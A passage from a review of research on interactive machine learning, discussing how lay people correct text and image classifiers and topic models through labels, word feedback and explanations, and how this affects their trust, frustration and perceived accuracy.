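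To undo this influence, Daee and colleagues assumed that people combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. Dividing the odds of a person's answer by the odds of the estimate then leaves only what the person added. For "best", the estimate was 0.89, and people who saw it answered 0.90 on average. These probabilities correspond to odds of 8.1 and 9, so people added a factor of only 1.1. For "recommend", the estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74. This gives a factor of about 15, so people had knowledge that was missing from the model.

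Without this correction, the model multiplies its own odds by the odds from the person's answer, which exaggerates agreement and understates disagreement. If each term is considered separately, "best" would rise from 0.89 to 0.99 although the person had only agreed with the model, and "recommend" would end up at 0.35 although the person had said 0.74.

Before any feedback, the model's mean squared error on 4,649 other reviews was 1.835. Using the answers directly reduced it to 1.749 for the group that did not see the estimates and 1.744 for the group that did. Correcting for the estimates' influence reduced the second group's error further, to 1.705, and the predictions improved for each of the 22 people. Feedback from people who saw the estimates was therefore no less useful than the other group's, but some of its value was lost without the correction.

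The correction may remove agreement that people would have reached without seeing the estimates. People who never saw the estimates still partly agreed with them, presumably because both were often right, but after the correction the correlation between answers and estimates was about zero (−0.017). The method also assumes that people combine probabilities rationally, and Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always do so.

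### A simulated user who knows the answer

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a widely applicable method for learning from corrected explanations. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME to produce the explanations. It works as follows:

1. The program trains a classifier on a few labelled texts and selects an unlabelled one, usually a text about which the classifier is uncertain.
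2. It shows the person the text, the predicted label and the words that LIME identifies as important.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words, the person marks them.
4. For each marked word, the program makes one or more copies of the text in which it changes that word but keeps the label. These copies are called *counterexamples*.
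5. It adds the text and the copies to the training data, retrains the classifier and starts again.

Suppose the text is a hockey email and the person marks the poster's name. The method then adds copies of the email with other names to the training data, all labelled as hockey, which makes the name less useful for predicting the label. The method can be used with any classifier because it changes only the training data.

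In Teso and Kersting's experiments, a program made the corrections instead of lay people. It always gave the right label and marked every irrelevant item in the explanation. In one experiment, the researchers put a small patch in a corner of each picture of clothing. The patch's shade revealed the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections scored 98% on the training pictures but 48% on the test pictures. One counterexample per picture raised the test score to 82%, and five raised it to 86%. This is good evidence that the update works when the corrections are perfect.

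Even a perfect correction helps only if the model is suitable. In another experiment with small coloured images, two rules always gave the same answer, so labels could not show which one was intended. When corrections pointed to the intended rule, a standard support vector machine hardly changed and kept using both. A version that favours solutions with few features moved towards the intended rule.

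The text experiment used the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, without headers and footers. Teso and Kersting used automatic feature selection to choose about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user marked any other word that appeared in an explanation. With these corrections, the explanations matched the list better throughout training. But the researchers used the same list to generate the corrections and to judge the explanations, so the result mainly shows that the classifier learned to follow the list, not that it became more accurate. Feature selection also picks words that predict the label in the data, so the list may well have included names such as "Keith", which a real person would reject.

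Simulations with users of this kind leave out most of the difficulties covered so far. These users never overlook a shortcut, reject "problems", lose patience or let the program's own estimates influence them. Teso and Kersting note that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving counterexamples less weight in that case. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the same work, Teso and Kersting (2018) add that early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse people. They recommend showing explanations only after the classifier has had some initial training.

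*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tests imperfect feedback from a simulated user on two sets of images with a planted square. When the feedback covered the whole square, counterexamples raised accuracy by 20 and 29 percentage points. When it covered only part of the square, they raised accuracy by 7 and 3 points, because the altered copies of the images still contained the rest of the square. Partial feedback weakened a second method much less. This method penalized the model for relying on the marked area, and it still raised accuracy by 20 and 24 points.

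Another of the methods in that comparison raised accuracy by 18 and 12 points even when the feedback was arbitrary, so an improvement after feedback does not prove that the feedback was good. Experimenters can check for this with a control, such as the "random teacher" in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which accepts or rejects suggestions by chance. Most of that paper's other experiments use an oracle, and only some use a human teacher.

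People can also perform worse than a simulation of their behaviour predicts. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), participants used explanations to work out what a model would do. In several conditions, only the best performers did as well as the simulation had predicted. Some of the others misunderstood the explanations or ignored them. The participants were not asked to correct the model, but someone who misreads an explanation is unlikely to correct a model well.

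### The CAIPI trust questionnaire

Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. The students watched three sessions, without correcting anything, in which a program supposedly learned to recognize tiny black-and-white images whose top two corners were white. Every session showed the same images and the same predictions, three wrong followed by two right, and only the explanations differed.

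| Students who answered yes, out of 17 | No explanations | Explanations that became correct | Explanations that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned to classify correctly | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| It learned the correct rule | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| I would like to check ten more images | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Wrong explanations greatly reduced the students' belief in the program, although its predictions were no worse. This was sensible, because a program with the wrong rule will probably fail on other images. Correct explanations mainly strengthened the belief that the program had learned the correct rule. However, the sample was small, and the students already knew the correct rule, so they could easily tell when an explanation was wrong. The questionnaire measured how people react to watching a model learn, not how they react to having their own corrections accepted or ignored.

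### Scarce training data as an explanation

The conflicting results on accuracy might depend on how much training data each classifier had. A person can supply useful words that a classifier has not yet seen when it has few labelled texts, but a classifier trained on many texts has already learned them. Similarly, Teso and colleagues write that a handful of explanations is often worth many labels. The table lists studies that tested classifiers on texts from the same source as the training data.

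| Study | Labelled training texts | Effect of word feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Raghavan and colleagues, baseball messages | 7 | F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Raghavan and colleagues, baseball messages | 22 | F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Wong and colleagues | 24 | Average F1 rose with locally weighted regression and with a support vector machine |
| Stumpf and colleagues, keyword feedback | 50 | Accuracy of 59% or 77%, depending on the update method, against 64% without it |
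| EluciDebug | 10, plus an average of 47 from each participant | F1 of 0.85 against 0.77 for labels only, but no demonstrated gain with the full vocabulary |
| Wu and colleagues, 25 practitioners | 400 | No gain |
| Daee and colleagues | 500 | Error fell by 5%, or 7% with the correction |
| Wu and colleagues, simulations | 400 | Small gain |
| Wu and colleagues, simulations | 800 | No significant change |
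| Wu and colleagues, simulations | 4,000 | Small loss |

The table partly supports the explanation. Real people's word choices produced the clearest gains with a few dozen texts or fewer, and the simulations, which varied only the amount of data, show a decline from gain to loss. But the gain in the simulations was small, and it appeared with as many training reviews as the 25 practitioners had when they failed to improve their classifiers.

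The practitioners' result is also hard to reconcile with that of Daee and colleagues, whose participants reduced the error of the rating model, which had slightly more training reviews. Relative to the number of features, data were even scarcer for the practitioners, whose classifier had about 16 words and phrases for every training review, while the rating model had fewer than two. Yet word feedback helped only the rating model. A more likely reason for the difference is how each program used the feedback. The practitioners could only keep or delete a word, whereas the rating model treated a person's answer as evidence and weighed it against the data.

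The update method also affects whether corrections help. In Stumpf and colleagues' study, the same keywords made the classifier worse with one method and better with another, a difference that scarcity cannot explain. In Wong and colleagues' study, the same word choices improved the classifier for more participants with locally weighted regression than with a support vector machine.

People are less needed to supply missing vocabulary as the training data grow, because the classifier eventually finds the words by itself. But more data from the same collection does not correct a shortcut. If a poster's name goes with a label throughout the collection, additional texts only make the classifier more certain of that link. The crowdworkers who improved the atheism classifier on web pages were correcting a fault of this kind, which had little to do with scarcity of data. None of the studies in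 the table tested the corrected classifiers on texts from another source, so they cannot show whether people's corrections of such faults remain useful as training data accumulate.

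## Frustration, trust and expected improvement when explanations and feedback are varied

The EluciDebug experiment tested explanations and word feedback only together. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and feedback separately and asked people how frustrated they would be with a classifier, how much they would trust it and whether they expected it to improve.

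### Sorting the boss's email

Smith-Renner and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 180 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. More than 70% of the workers said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. The workers imagined having to sort their boss's inbox and deciding whether a program would be worth using. Each worker reviewed 20 messages from the hockey and baseball newsgroups, along with the program's prediction for each.

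Half the workers saw an explanation, which highlighted three words in the message. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words they considered most useful and the sport those words indicated. This made six groups of about 30 people.

The two experiments differed only in the quality of the Naive Bayes classifier. The weak model was trained on 16 messages. It classified 76.5% of the test messages correctly and misclassified five of the 20 that participants saw. The strong model was trained on 200 messages, classified 94.4% of the test messages correctly and misclassified two of the 20.

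Neither model learned during the session, because Smith-Renner and colleagues wanted to study how people reacted to giving feedback, regardless of its effect. With each message, the researchers reminded participants in the feedback groups that the program would use their feedback only after all 20 messages, so these participants had no reason to think it was ignoring their feedback. They answered the questionnaire without seeing an updated model.

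The questionnaire's statements about frustration and trust both concerned future use. The one about frustration began "I would feel frustrated if I were to use this model", so it measured the frustration people expected, not their irritation during the session. People who had given feedback were rating a program they believed was about to improve, which may account for some of the benefit of feedback described below.

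The table shows the share of each group that agreed with the two statements, at least slightly.

| Explanation | Feedback | Weak model: would be frustrated | Weak model: would trust it | Strong model: would be frustrated | Strong model: would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 50% | 57% | 7% | 90% |
| No | Labels | 27% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
| No | Words | 23% | 77% | 20% | 63% |
| Yes | None | 73% | 30% | 23% | 73% |
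| Yes | Labels | 62% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Yes | Words | 48% | 45% | 10% | 83% |

### Explanations of a weak model

With the weak model, explanations significantly increased frustration and reduced trust. Both kinds of feedback significantly reduced frustration and increased trust.

Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to frustrate people by exposing faults that they could not fix. If so, explanations should have increased frustration most among people who had no way of giving feedback. But explanations raised the share of people who expected to be frustrated by 23 percentage points among those who gave no feedback, 35 points among those who gave labels and 25 points among those who chose words. The interaction between explanations and feedback was far from significant (F = 0.06). (The paper gives the p-value as 0.094, but an F of 0.06 corresponds to about 0.94.) Explanation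 without feedback was still the most frustrating combination, but only because explanations and the lack of feedback each added to frustration separately.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni summarise the result differently, saying that people lose trust when they see explanations of a poor model and that the chance to give feedback then makes their trust "rally". The experiment could not show this, because each person saw only one version and rated it once, at the end. Trust was also lower among people who had both an explanation and word feedback (45%) than among those who had neither (57%).

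People's written reasons mostly concerned the quality of the model. Of those who saw explanations, 81% wrote that it was not good enough, compared with 26% of the others. The direction of this gap matches the ratings, but its size is uncertain because the two figures average about 53%, while the paper reports 40% for all participants together. One participant who saw explanations wrote, "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases."

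Everybody saw the same predictions, so the highlighted words caused the difference. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because a model trained on 16 messages relies on many coincidences, and its explanations showed this more clearly than five mistakes in 20 could. The students who watched CAIPI's explanations stay wrong had reacted similarly.

The method of choosing which words to highlight may also have made the model look worse than it was. Smith-Renner and colleagues highlighted the words with the largest difference in probability between the two sports, whereas naive Bayes uses the ratio of the probabilities. Suppose "will" has a probability of 0.040 in hockey messages and 0.030 in baseball messages, while "puck" has 0.008 and 0.001. "Puck" favours hockey by 8 to 1 and "will" by only 1.3 to 1, but the program would highlight "will" first because its difference is larger (0.010 against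 0.007). Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also highlight words that favour the sport the model did not choose. They say this happened more often with the weak model and could explain some of the frustration.

The experiment is poor evidence on whether correcting a model lowers people's opinion of its accuracy, because the results are hard to interpret. According to one passage of the paper, feedback made people consider the weak model more accurate, but according to another, word feedback made them consider it less accurate than no feedback did. The second passage includes a statistical test, which was significant. But 85% of the people who chose words agreed that the model could tell the two sports apart, compared with 80% of those who gave no feedback. The average rating among people who chose words could still have been lower if they agreed less strongly.

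Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude from research on explanations and trust that developers or experts should give the feedback where possible, because ordinary users may lose trust in a faulty system. When only users can give it, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest collecting it indirectly, for example in a separate survey that does not tell people the explanations come from the system they use. This might preserve trust, but in the case of the weak model that trust would be unwarranted.

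### Explanations of a strong model

The strong model frustrated people much less than the weak one, with average ratings of 2.6 and 3.9 out of 7. Neither explanations nor feedback changed frustration significantly. Explanations now seemed to reassure people, as 80% of those who saw them called the model good enough, compared with 65% of the others. One participant wrote of the program's reasoning, "I agreed with it most of the time." People who saw explanations also felt they understood the model better, though the difference was only just significant.

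The effect of feedback on trust depended on whether people also saw explanations. People who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations trusted the model most (90%), and those who chose words without seeing an explanation trusted it least (63%). Only these two groups differed significantly from each other after correction for multiple comparisons.

Smith-Renner and colleagues advise designers not to ask for detailed feedback without an explanation. They suggest that people may not want to provide details without knowing why the model needs them or how best to help. The evidence for this advice is indirect. In the most relevant comparison, 83% of people who chose words with an explanation trusted the model, compared with 63% of those who chose words without one, and the difference was not significant.

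A simpler possibility is that being asked for three words about every message makes people think the program needs a lot of help, even when it has sorted 18 out of 20 correctly. People who had no explanation and only checked labels also trusted the model less than those who were not asked for feedback (70% against 90%), although this difference was not significant either.

The contrast between the two models is suggestive, but it comes from comparing separate experiments. Smith-Renner and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the weak or strong model, or test whether the effects of feedback differed between them. Trust in the strong model also had little room to rise, because 90% of people already trusted it without giving any feedback.

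### Expecting the model to correct itself

In both experiments, people on average expected the model to do better on the next set of messages. Choosing words raised this expectation compared with giving no feedback and, with the strong model, also compared with giving labels. Some people who had only given labels thought this was not enough. One wrote that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate".

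Explanations had no significant effect on how much participants expected the classifier to improve. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted an effect because people who can explain their mistakes often learn from them, and participants might assume the same of a program.

Many people expected the program to improve even though they had given it no feedback. With the weak model, 76% of those who chose words expected it to do better, as did 59% of those who gave labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. The researchers also showed participants a message that the model had sorted wrongly and asked which folder it would choose now. Of the people who had given feedback, 82% predicted the correct folder, compared with 53% of those who had given none.

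Among the people without feedback, 63% of those who had seen no explanations expected a correction, compared with 43% of those who had seen explanations. If anything, explanations lowered this expectation, but each figure comes from only 30 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

The 53% probably overstates how many people thought the model could correct itself. Some may have forgotten that it had made a mistake on that message and reasonably guessed that a model with 75% accuracy would get it right. The procedure may also have misled some participants, because everyone, including those in the groups without feedback, told the researchers the correct folder for each message. The instructions said that this answer was for the researchers and not for the model, but participants could easily have thought it would improve the model.

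The written answers are better evidence that some participants wrongly believed a model improves on its own. Of the 60 people who gave no feedback, 17 (28%) expected the weak model to learn from its mistakes. One wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13% pointed out that the model had nothing to learn from. In the experiment with the strong model, 19% of all participants described it as teaching itself, and one believed that the machine "gains consciousness" with experience.

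A person who expects a program to improve by itself has less reason to correct it and may be disappointed later. Neither experiment ran long enough to observe this. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling people what happens to their feedback and how accurate the model could become. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing them the improvements after each update.

### What the labels and words were worth

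After the sessions, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the original classifier. For label feedback, they added the 20 messages to the training data with the participant's labels. For word feedback, they raised each chosen word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant named and lowered it by 20% for the other. If the weight is the word's probability, this multiplies the ratio between the two sports by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. In the invented example, "goal" would then favour hockey by 7.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that 20% worked well, but that it is unclear why or whether another figure would work better.

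| Model | Accuracy before | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Word feedback eliminated about 41% of the weak model's errors and 25% of the strong model's, while label feedback eliminated about 30% and 13%. The smaller gains for the strong model fit the idea that people's knowledge helps most when training data are scarce. The comparison between words and labels is less clear, because one group supplied 60 words and the other 20 labels, and the researchers did not adjust for the difference in effort.

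These results also extend those of the EluciDebug experiment, in which word feedback helped a classifier restricted to a short list of words. Smith-Renner and colleagues describe no such restriction on their classifier, so word feedback seems able to improve an ordinary Naive Bayes classifier too, at least when it has few training messages.

Participants often disagreed with the model about which words were important. Of the words they chose, 76.9% with the weak model and 54% with the strong model were not among the model's top three for that message. People who saw the explanations repeated more of the model's words than those who did not (28% against 21% for the weak model, and 52% against 40% for the strong one). This may be a mild form of the anchoring described earlier, or the highlighting may have reminded people of good words they would otherwise have missed. But seeing explanations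 changed the accuracy of the corrected classifiers by less than 0.2 percentage points.

None of these figures measures how well people remove shortcuts. Participants could name useful words but could not reject highlighted ones, so a shortcut kept its weight no matter how many better words they named. The researchers had already deleted the sender line from every message, which removed an obvious source of shortcuts. They also tested the classifiers on messages from the same newsgroups, where any remaining shortcuts would still have worked.

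For the same reason, the experiments do not show that explanations are useless for correcting a model. Anyone who reads a message can see that "goalie" suggests hockey without knowing how the classifier works. But people cannot object to the classifier's use of a poster's name until they know that it uses the name.

### When a change seems to have no effect

Participants in the email experiments knew that the program would use their feedback later. The students described earlier who complained that their corrections had little effect had no such explanation. A program may discard a correction or apply it with an effect too small to notice. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* adds that users may expect larger and faster changes than a model can make.

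Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, measured how closely topic models follow people's instructions. Unlike a classifier, a topic model receives no labels. It finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and represents each document as a mixture of topics. People can correct the topics by adding, removing or reordering words, or by merging or splitting topics. The word lists are part of the model, so people can often see immediately whether it has made the change they wanted.

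Kumar and colleagues defined *control* over a word's position in a topic as the actual change in the word's rank divided by the change the person asked for. A score of 1 means the word moved exactly as asked, and a negative score means it moved in the opposite direction.

In one example, a simulated user added "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th. A method that used *constraints*, which discourage the model from assigning the word to any other topic, moved it up to 631st. If the user wanted it in first place, the control score is (1,035 − 631)/(1,035 − 1), or 0.39. However, "injustice" was so rare in the documents that it could not have reached the top ten even if the model had assigned every occurrence to law. A person looking at the top words would not have seen it and might have concluded that the request had no effect, although the word had risen as far as the data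 allowed.

Another method put "injustice" first. It used *informed priors*, which raise a word's count much as dragging a bar does in EluciDebug.

Informed priors also apply bad corrections. When a simulated user tried to create a topic from randomly chosen words, one version of this method had a control score of 0.98, while constraints scored 0.08. Constraints generally produced more coherent topics. When a model doesn't seem to apply a correction, this may therefore prevent a poor correction from making the results worse, but users would need an explanation to know that.

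Kumar and colleagues used simulated users, so they could not measure frustration. They cite an earlier study by Smith and colleagues for the claim that people become frustrated if a topic model does not apply their changes as expected.

### Noticing disobedience without more frustration

In *Digging into User Control* (2020), Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues tried the same methods with 100 people recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They organised about 9,000 tweets complaining about airlines, as if preparing a travel blog post, and spent about half an hour improving ten topics. Each person used constraints or one of two versions of informed priors, which relied on different algorithms. The researchers excluded five people whose questionnaire answers did not match what they had done, leaving 95.

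| Average | Constraints | Informed priors, faster version | Informed priors, slower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured control (1 = perfect) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Agreement that the tool made the requested changes (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Wait after each change | 15 to 20 seconds (19.3) | 15.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Time spent on the task | 31 minutes | 33 minutes | 35 minutes |

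People noticed when the model did not make the changes they asked for. Those who used constraints rated it significantly lower on making these changes, especially on adding words and changing their order. But neither frustration nor trust differed significantly between the three methods. Average frustration was also not consistently lower when the model made the requested changes more reliably. The slower version of informed priors made them nearly as well as the faster one, yet people found it about as frustrating as constraints.

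Waiting may have mattered more. The average wait with constraints was 19.3 seconds, close to that of the slower version, and the least frustrating method was also the quickest. When asked what they disliked, 42 of the 95 people mentioned slowness and 21 mentioned a lack of control.

The study does not prove that ignoring users' instructions is harmless. With about 30 people per method, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in frustration. The methods also differed in speed and stability. Even the constraints method applied most instructions, so nobody used a program that ignored them completely.

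Participants seem more annoyed in their written remarks than in their ratings. When asked what had been unexpected, 35 people mentioned a lack of control. One complained that a change of word order had not happened "even though I tried it three times". That person was using the faster version of informed priors, which had the highest control score overall. Such remarks show that some people are bothered when the changes they request aren't made, but not how much frustration this caused or whether another method would have caused less.

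People who used constraints also finished sooner, by only two to four minutes, though the difference was significant. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that some gave up because the program seemed to ignore them. The constraint users also made fewer changes (27 on average, against 33 and 37), but that difference was not significant.

Of the 95 participants, 98% thought their final topics were better than the originals, but an automatic measure of coherence improved for only 42%. The measure may be inaccurate here, since it relies on how words are used in Wikipedia, which lacks many of the words found in tweets. Even so, people's impression that they have improved a model is weak evidence that they have.

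### Ignored input in human teams

Researchers who study feedback to computers often refer to experiments on human teams. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995), for example, experimented with existing management teams, varying whether the leader considered the members' input and how much that input influenced the decision. Consideration affected how fair the members thought the procedure was, their commitment to the decision, their attachment to the group and their trust in the leader. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) summarises the finding as people losing trust when the team ignored their feedback, and suggests that something similar could happen with computer systems.

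The comparison has limits. A leader who rejects a suggestion can still show that she considered it, for instance by giving her reasons. When a classifier displays only new predictions, people cannot tell whether it weighed their correction against the data or discarded it. The topic-model researchers propose that when a system cannot follow an instruction, it could explain why.

*When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* examined a more deceptive situation called *pseudo voice*, in which managers ask employees for their opinions but have no intention of considering them. In a survey of 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare organisation, employees who perceived pseudo voice spoke up less, and this was associated with more conflict in their groups. The survey cannot establish causation, and it did not measure trust as an outcome. However, if a program depends on corrections,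 people who stop offering them could be as serious a problem as people who trust it less.

### Suggesting words to a content moderator

Inviting people to contribute can also raise their trust. *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) reports an experiment with 676 people on systems that decide whether to flag online posts. The 18 groups of participants differed in whether AI, people or both moderated the posts, how open the system was about its decisions, and whether it flagged the post. In the most interactive version, participants could suggest words for the system to use.

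Letting people give feedback increased their trust. According to the analysis, it did so by increasing their sense of agency, the feeling of having some influence over the system. Overall, people trusted AI as much as human moderators, but their trust in AI depended on which assumptions about machines came to mind when they learned that AI was the moderator.

This result seems to conflict with the one from the email experiment, where people trusted the strong model less when they had to choose words without an explanation. But the tasks were quite different. Participants in the email experiment had to supply words for all 20 messages, including the 18 that the model had sorted correctly. Also, whether a message is about hockey has a correct answer, while what counts as a harmful post is partly a matter of opinion, so making a suggestion may feel more like having a say in the program's rules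 than repairing a fault.

Trust rose because people could make suggestions. The finding does not show whether the system deserved the extra trust, or how people would react if they later found that it had never used their suggestions. In Penn State's account of the research, Molina says future work could look at how to help people understand AI as well as trust it.

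## Trust and perceived accuracy when people only believe their corrections are used

The workers who sorted their boss's email rated the classifier before it had supposedly learned anything from them. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants corrected a system, waited while it appeared to learn from the corrections, and then reviewed its next batch of results. The researchers had prepared all the results by hand, so the corrections had no effect on them.

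When corrections really update a program, people who give them end up with a different program from people who don't. If they also trust it more, the reason may be that the program improved, not that they gave feedback. The deception avoids this problem by showing both groups the same results, fixed in advance, so any difference in their ratings must come from what they did or what the researchers told them. The experiment is less realistic, however, because people who correct the same kind of mistake several times may see it return, and they have to take the researchers' word that the system is learning.

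### Correcting boxes around faces

In the 2020 experiment, 153 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. The system was supposed to draw a box around every human face, but it sometimes missed a face or put a box around another object. About half the participants corrected these mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would use their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. The other participants only said whether each result was right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

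Within each half, the system's accuracy either rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 photographs, so only the timing of the mistakes differed. After each round, participants estimated how accurate the system had been. At the end, they rated three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably".

People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy and reported less trust, whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed level. The gap in trust was a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise if the system seemed to respond to corrections and fall if it did not, as in human teams.

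The participants had noticed the changes in accuracy. Those who saw it rise rated the system's development much more positively than the others did. Among the people who corrected boxes, those who saw accuracy rise also agreed more strongly than those who saw no change that the system used their input correctly. This apparent proof that their corrections worked did not detectably make up for the loss of trust. With only about 25 people in each of the six groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the three accuracy patterns.

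Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes makes them easier to remember. A participant confirms a good result quickly but has to work on a bad one, so the bad ones take more time and leave a stronger impression. Participants may also have found the work a nuisance. The experiment did not measure what they remembered. It also cannot separate the effect of redrawing boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning, because the same participants did the redrawing and held the belief.

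### Separating the corrections from the belief

In the first experiment of *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), the same three researchers separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of being told that it was learning. Participants either corrected the boxes or only judged them right or wrong. In each group, the researchers told some participants that the system was learning and others that it was not. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

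The analysis covered 107 people in four groups. Honeycutt and colleagues reused their 2020 data for two groups and recruited new participants only for the other two. They therefore did not assign people at random across all four groups, and the experiment is not a fully independent replication of the 2020 study.

| Measure | Correcting boxes, compared with judging them | Believing the system learns, compared with not |
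|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower, but not significantly (F = 3.71) | No significant difference (F = 0.17) |
| Perceived change over the three rounds | Significantly more negative (F = 3.95) | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The abstract nevertheless says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 experiment. In the new one the system never improved, and the test on trust found nothing. (The paper gives the p-value for estimated accuracy as 0.050, but an F of 3.71 corresponds to about 0.057.)

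The one significant result is also weak evidence. It only just passed the usual threshold, and it is one of six tests in the table. Even if neither factor had any effect, the chance of at least one of the six coming out significant would be roughly one in four.

These results do not overturn the 2020 finding that correcting boxes lowers trust. If the effect is as large as it seemed then, an experiment with 107 people would detect it only a little over 60% of the time. The evidence on whether correcting images lowers trust therefore consists of one experiment that found a loss and a smaller, overlapping one that did not.

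Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference to anything the experiment measured. Yet participants who held that belief watched the system make as many mistakes after each supposed update as before. To them, it must have looked much like a system that ignores corrections, and in human teams a leader who ignores corrections would be expected to lose trust. But the belief may not have been firm. These participants gave an average rating of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, only slightly above neutral, when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback. A low rating could mean that a person doubted the system was using their feedback, or believed it was but thought it was learning badly. Honeycutt and colleagues did not ask about frustration, so the experiment cannot show whether people were annoyed without trusting the system any less.

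In all four groups, estimates of accuracy fell between the first and third rounds, although the true figure never moved.

### The same procedure with text

The paper's other two experiments used the Naive Bayes classifier mentioned earlier, which decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Honeycutt and colleagues deliberately made it flawed by training it on only the first 70% of each book, so its training data lacked words that appear only later. This mattered most for history, because that book was chronological and its vocabulary changed with the period.

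They also corrupted three words, "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", by swapping their values for the two subjects. If "hardware" had favoured computer science by 10 to 1, it would now favour history by 10 to 1.

Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. For each they saw the predicted subject and the five words that had counted most towards it. The classifier was right 80% of the time in every round, which means three mistakes per round. There were three groups:

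- One group gave no feedback to the classifier and believed that its answers would go to researchers for quality control.
- A second corrected wrong predictions and rated how relevant the five words were.
- A third did the same and also edited the list, choosing the words that they themselves considered most relevant and putting them in order.

The second and third groups waited 45 seconds between rounds for an update that never happened. The first text experiment used 144 crowdworkers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The second text experiment used 94 students from a computer science department, who are not lay participants, and varied the order of the rounds.

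| Measure | 144 crowdworkers | 94 students |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Effect of feedback on trust | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
| Effect of feedback on rated relevance of the words | Not significant (p = 0.62) | Not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Estimated accuracy over time | Rose in each round | Rose from first round to third |
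| Rated relevance over time | No clear change | Rose from first round to third |

Editing the words had no detectable effect on people's opinion of the classifier. But all the groups, including those who believed they were only doing quality control, thought the classifier was getting better, even though it had not changed.

The order of the passages may have caused part of that impression among the crowdworkers. When Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order, the rise in estimated accuracy explained only about a quarter as much of the variation in people's answers, though the change of participants may also have contributed to this difference. Some rise remained, perhaps because people believed that programs improve simply by running, as many did in the email experiments. But that belief should also have raised estimates of the face detector's accuracy, which went down.

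People's impression that a classifier is improving is therefore a poor check on whether their corrections work. These participants would probably have told a developer that their feedback had helped, even though the program used none of it.

Studies in this field rarely give ordinary people a chance to correct faults in a text classifier that the researchers knew in advance. The corrupted words could have provided such a test, but Honeycutt and colleagues do not report whether anyone caught them. The third group's edited lists should show whether they did, at least for passages where one of the three words appeared among the top five.

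This would not have been quite the same test as finding a shortcut. "Hardware" is a plausible word that counts toward the wrong class, so the right correction is to keep it and assign it to computer science. A participant who just removed it would have discarded good evidence. A shortcut, such as a poster's name in an email about hockey, should be removed altogether. Still, the lists might show whether people notice a very visible fault, such as a classifier treating "hardware" as a sign of history.

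### Objective and subjective corrections

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast between images and text to the kind of correction involved. A face is either inside a box or it isn't, so people who redraw a box are fixing an obvious error and come to see the system as faulty. Choosing the five words that best indicate that a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system to think the way they do, which people tend to enjoy.

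The researchers cite earlier work in which feedback had good effects. According to their summary, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly. In another study they cite, users of a program that recommends academic papers considered the same recommendations more relevant when they could change its settings. In both cases people were fitting a system to their preferences.

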